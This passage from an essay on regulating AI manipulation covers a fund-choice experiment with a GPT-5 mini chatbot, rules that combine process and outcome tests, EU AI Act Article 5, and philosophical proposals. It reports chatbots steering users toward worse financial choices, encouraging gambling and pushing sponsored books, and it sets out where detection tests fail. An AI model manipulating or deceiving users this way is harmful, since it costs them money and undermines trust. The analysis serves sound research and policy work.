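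Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested the effect of the goal directly. Participants chose between two providers of the same virtual index fund. One charged less for each purchase, while the other took a smaller share at the end. For any monthly payment:

*final value = (payment − purchase fee) × (1 − closing fee) × growth of the index*

Suppose one provider charges £1 per purchase and 10% at the end, and another charges £5 and 2%. If Marta pays in £100 a month, each payment is worth £89.10 with the first provider and £93.10 with the second, before growth. If she pays in £20 a month, they are worth £17.10 and £14.70. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the market doesn't affect which provider is better for her, but she has to do the sums to find out which one is.

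A random draw decided which provider a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini would promote. Compared with people who got no advice, people were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 29.3 points less likely when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The same system could therefore help or harm people, depending on the goal it was given.

Concealing the goal may not have been essential to the chatbot's influence, which was about the same when participants learned that a bank provided it and had a financial interest in their choice. In the *DISARM* experiment, by contrast, labels that revealed the assistant's hidden aims and its tactics greatly reduced its effect. A general warning about a conflict of interest may be less useful than pointing out a specific attempt to influence someone as it happens, but the experiments were too different to establish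 this.

Greubel and colleagues also had people give advice for a commission. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about equally often, but the chatbot had more influence. Its advice scored higher on persuasiveness, which accounted for a considerable part of the difference in influence. But GPT-5 mini both wrote the chatbot's advice and did the scoring, so the scores may be biased toward its style.

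### Changing minds and doing harm

Unlike most of the other evidence in this section, the fund experiment also measured whether people made a choice that left them worse off, because choosing the worse provider leaves a person with less money however the market performs. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, the model sometimes argued for the steady fund and sometimes for the risky one, and either could suit a particular investor. Those studies counted persuasion as a success for the model whether it led a cautious saver to gamble recklessly or a reckless gambler to be more careful.

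The researchers used changes in belief and behavior as a stand-in for harm, which they couldn't ethically cause. They call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because the changes may have come from ordinary persuasion as well as from manipulative cues. King also cautions that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

The results show that the number of manipulative cues a model uses is a poor predictor of how much it will influence people, but they don't measure how often a process test and a test of harm would disagree. If Marta's assistant frightened her out of a terrible investment, it would have used a manipulative cue and changed her mind, so propensity and efficacy would both be high, but an outcome test would find no harm.

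To separate the effects of goals and tactics, researchers could use the two fund providers and assign savers to one of four assistants. Two would promote the better provider and two the worse one. In each pair, one assistant would be told to use the cues and the other to avoid them. All four would have the same rule against lying. If savers' outcomes depend mostly on the assistant's goal, the two assistants promoting the worse provider would do similar damage, although only one would fail a cue count. The assistant that used cues to promote the better provider would also fail the count, even though it made most of its users richer.

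## Should a standard require both tests, either test, or something else?

Counting cues doesn't predict what happens to users, so a regulator who cares about both process and outcome can't just use the cheaper test. The regulator has to decide how to combine the two.

A "both" rule forbids influence only if it fails both the process test and the outcome test, so it forbids the false deadline only when Marta loses money. An "either" rule forbids influence that fails at least one test, so it also forbids the lie that makes her richer and the sound advice that leaves her worse off. A split standard applies the tests to different parties. The model must follow a process rule in every conversation, while its developer must measure what happens to users and act on any harm it finds.

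### How errors combine

Suppose the process test wrongly flags 20% of innocent conversations and misses 30% of manipulative ones, while the outcome test wrongly flags 10% and misses 40%. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one test doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely.

- A "both" rule flags an innocent conversation only if both tests get it wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%). It catches a manipulative one only if both tests get it right (0.7 × 0.6 = 42%), so it misses 58%.
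- An "either" rule clears an innocent conversation only if both tests clear it (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%), so it flags 28%. It misses a manipulative one only if both tests miss it (0.3 × 0.4 = 12%).

Real errors are unlikely to be exactly independent. The table shows how far the results could move.

| How the errors overlap | "Both": innocent flagged | "Both": manipulative missed | "Either": innocent flagged | "Either": manipulative missed |
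|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As much as possible** | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| **Independent** | 2% | 58% | 28% | 12% |
| **As little as possible** | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

If the two tests tend to be wrong about the same conversations, a second test adds little, and requiring both tests or either one works much like using a single test. This could happen if one model judge reads the same transcript for both tests and misunderstands it. But there are also reasons to expect the tests to err on different conversations. A cue count may flag a vivid warning about mixing medicines that saves someone's life, and miss a chatbot that does measurable damage by overwhelming people with one-sided facts. An auditor would have to run both tests on the same conversations to find out, because the separate error rates don't show how much the errors overlap.

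Which rule is better also depends on how common manipulation is and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative and the two tests' errors are independent. The "both" rule catches 42 of them and wrongly flags 198 others, while the "either" rule catches 88 and wrongly flags 2,772. The "either" rule therefore does less damage only if missing a manipulative conversation is at least 56 times as bad as flagging one that isn't. That could easily be true if a flag only means that somebody rereads the conversation, but it is much less plausible if a flag leads to a large fine.

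These calculations assume that everyone agrees which conversations are manipulative. When people disagree about whether a lie with a good outcome is manipulative, they are disputing the definition, not measurement errors. For them, choosing between "both" and "either" also means choosing what to prohibit.

### A "both" rule in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is close to a "both" rule. It bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets three conditions:

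- *Technique:* The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- *Distortion:* The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, people make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- *Harm:* This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

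In its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets the prohibition as applying only when a system meets all of these conditions and there is a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

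Despite the word "purposefully", proving the technique doesn't require showing that a person intended it. The European Commission says that a system can count if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because human raters approved of them. The chatbots that learned to encourage gambling would therefore meet this condition. Manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions. False statements that a model makes by accident may not count as deceptive techniques if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

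To establish distortion, regulators can show that the technique is likely to impair people's decisions, without proving that it already has. The European Commission borrows this approach from EU consumer law, under which regulators judge how a practice would affect an average consumer. They don't have to show that a certain percentage of people were misled, so they wouldn't necessarily need a trial with thousands of savers. If a system tailors its influence to individuals, regulators can consider its effect on a particular person instead of an average consumer.

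Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum amount. The European Commission lists factors to consider, including how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also says the effect on each individual must be significant. A false countdown that costs 2 million customers 50p each would therefore probably not be banned, even though the number of people affected is one of the listed factors.

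Harm that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen doesn't count. This rule protects an assistant whose sound advice turns out badly because of something unexpected in the user's life. It wouldn't excuse a savings company for ignoring early withdrawals, because the company can foresee that some savers will need their money early.

Each extra condition makes it easier for a manipulative system to escape the standard. If a regulator could prove each of the three conditions in 70% of genuine cases, independently of the others, it could prove all three in only 34%. Law firms and policy groups that advise companies also tend to point out this difficulty. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and that some of the conditions are highly subjective.

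The high threshold is deliberate. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission says regulators should read the bans narrowly because of these fines. A "both" rule makes sense here because its main strength is that it rarely punishes the innocent.

The main weakness of requiring both tests shows in one of the Commission's examples. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. Quitting causes them some discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh it, so the ban doesn't cover the chatbot. The example doesn't mention whether users agreed to the subliminal messages. The Commission does mention consent in another example, about an app that openly uses subliminal techniques to teach languages, which it doesn't consider manipulative at all. A process test could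 easily distinguish these two products, but both are legal under Article 5.

The ban also has no endorsement test. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, urged lawmakers to protect people's preferences as well as their behavior, but the final wording refers only to behavior. In the tobacco case, significant harm would be hard to show, no matter how much Marta disliked the change in herself.

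Other European laws fill some of the gaps. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so if Marta lived in the EU, it would probably cover the false deadline even when the locked fund made her money. The EU therefore combines a narrow ban that carries very large fines with broader rules for commercial dealings, but those rules wouldn't necessarily help someone whom a free chatbot manipulated about politics or a friendship.

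The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the ban on manipulation still applies. They added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. The first, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), names a specific product and doesn't require proof of a distorted decision or significant harm.

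### What developers have to measure

The EU also has a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "harmful manipulation" and large cyberattacks among four risks that these companies should assess. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

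This is broader than Article 5 because it includes distorted beliefs even if nobody acts on them. It also includes persuasion as a method, so a chatbot that overwhelmed millions of voters with one-sided facts could qualify without threats or guilt trips. It is narrower in that manipulating one ordinary saver wouldn't count. It doesn't define "distortion", so someone has to decide whether a chatbot that changes a million minds with accurate arguments has distorted anything.

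The broad wording is less of a problem here than it would be in a ban, because it first requires a company to investigate. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats a model's ability to manipulate and its tendency to do so as separate sources of risk. It calls for testing in conditions that match how people will use the model, normally by independent evaluators as well as the company's own. A company can go without outside evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones and found none, or if its model is similar to one that has already passed a full assessment.

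Akbulut and colleagues argue for assessing process harm separately. They describe the AI Act and the Code as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That description is only partly right about Article 5, which also requires a manipulative technique, although a technique alone never breaks the ban.

One argument for testing a model's conduct is that testers can observe it before release. Another is that an attempt to manipulate someone can harm that person even if it fails.

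A split standard would assess conduct and outcomes separately. The assistant would break the conduct rule whenever it invented a deadline, whether or not Marta profited. If it gave her sound advice and she then lost her job, it would have done nothing wrong, but the developer would still count her £430 loss in its figures. One such loss would mean little, but if savers who used the assistant paid the penalty much more often than similar savers who read a plain comparison, the developer would have to find out why and change the product.

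This avoids the worst errors of an "either" rule, because nobody treats a single unlucky result as proof of manipulation. It can also detect influence that no list of cues covers. Some developers have begun to track such effects. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experimental threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm. That threshold wouldn't catch a savings assistant that costs each customer a few hundred pounds, because it is for severe misuse.

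The most serious objection to a split standard is that the developer decides what to measure and has an interest in finding nothing. It could choose a weak baseline, stop following users after a week, or blame any harm on unusually vulnerable customers. Outside evaluators can check some of this, but only if they have access to the data. The standard also has to specify what happens when many users come to harm even though the assistant followed its process rule. Requiring only a report may change nothing. An automatic fine would penalize companies for failing either test, and they may respond by no longer helping the people most likely to have bad outcomes.

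### Doing without a general definition

A split standard still needs a process rule for the model, and philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation to base it on. Some proposals try to avoid this problem.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks how designers could build systems that don't manipulate. Klenk's indifference account suggests the goal of choosing methods of influence because they show people the relevant reasons. Suppose a health assistant tells someone, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The developer could work out what the assistant would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons, perhaps a sentence about how much salt the meal contains. If the two messages differed greatly, that would suggest the assistant used shame because it works.

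This could guide training as well as audits, and it doesn't depend on a list of suspicious phrases. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, so wording alone can't show whether a statement is manipulative.

But many differences between the messages would be innocent. A version of Marta's pep talk that only revealed reasons would leave out most of the encouragement she wanted. Klenk accepts that the account needs to explain more clearly what it means to reveal reasons, and that the account might class all generative AI as manipulative. That result would make a ban unworkable, but it matters less for a design goal, which a developer can pursue without treating every departure from it as an offence.

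Barnhill advises identifying what people object to in a particular influence and deciding whether that feature is a problem. A regulator who followed this advice would ban invented deadlines and threats to withdraw friendship without first settling whether both are manipulation. The new European ban on sexual images works in a similar way. Under such bans, companies know in advance what they may not do, and an auditor can often check compliance by reading the conversation.

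But the regulator can list only the features it has thought of, and a model may switch to others. To decide whether a new tactic belongs on the list, the regulator needs some idea of what was wrong with the invented deadline, which would be at least a partial theory of manipulation.

**Relying on other rights.** Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates some other right. The false deadline would be wrong because it violates Marta's right not to be lied to by an adviser, and an assistant that used her private messages to find her weak points might violate her right to privacy. A practical advantage of this approach is that the law already protects many such rights. The European Commission makes a related point, saying that compliance with data protection and consumer law makes an AI system less likely to fall under the ban.

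Nagging is the hard case. If the assistant brings up the locked fund every day for a month, it tells no lies, makes no threats and reveals no secrets. Marta could claim a right to be left alone, but she opened the app herself and may have welcomed the first few reminders. A supporter of Gibert's view could say that the nagging therefore doesn't wrong her, which is hard to accept if it wears her down. They could instead give her a right against that kind of pressure, but then someone has to define the pressure, which brings back the original difficulty.

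Sunstein proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. He would keep the general idea of manipulation and accept an approximate definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he applies the right to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", his word for deliberate obstacles such as a needlessly difficult process for cancelling a subscription. Courts deal with approximate ideas all the time, and they could limit the right to clear cases, particularly those where someone lost money or time.

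People can't easily use a right, however, if they don't know it has been violated. When a chat assistant pushed sponsored books in the shopping experiment, fewer than a quarter of its users reported noticing any bias. A regulator could bring cases for them, but would first have to find the manipulation. An approximate definition also works better for a judge, who can spend weeks on one case, than for a model that has to apply it in millions of conversations.

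### The options applied to Marta

The table applies each option to the savings grid. For the legal right, it assumes that courts would hear only clear cases.

| Option | Sound advice that pays off | Sound advice that costs her | Lie that pays off | Lie that costs her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Both" rule** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| **"Either" rule** | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
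| **Split standard** | Allowed | Allowed, but the developer counts the loss | Forbidden | Forbidden, and the developer counts the loss |
| **Article 5(1)(a)** | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| **Code of Practice** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Designing for reasons** | Allowed | Allowed | Against the design goal | Against the design goal |
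| **Naming the feature** | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if the list includes false deadlines | Forbidden, if the list includes false deadlines |
| **Other rights** | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| **Limited legal right** | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear, since she lost nothing | Forbidden |

Article 5 differs from a simple "both" rule because it covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened. The same assistant tells the profitable lie and the costly one, so both lies should normally get the same verdict. A possible loss of £430 probably isn't significant harm in either case. If the penalty could take most of a saver's money, both lies would probably be illegal, including the one that made Marta richer. The Code doesn't cover any single conversation with Marta, but it might apply if the model behind the assistant could mislead savers across a country.

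Several options allow both pieces of sound advice and reject both lies, so the grid doesn't distinguish between them. The sales pitch with three true facts and no mention of the penalty separates them better. An assistant designed to reveal reasons would have mentioned the penalty, so Klenk's comparison should expose the omission. A list of named features would catch it only if the regulator had required assistants to disclose penalties. Gibert's approach would catch it only if savers had a right to that information, which financial regulation could give them. A split standard could use any of these as its process rule. If the rule missed the omission, outcome measurements might still reveal the problem, but only after enough savers had paid the undisclosed penalty.
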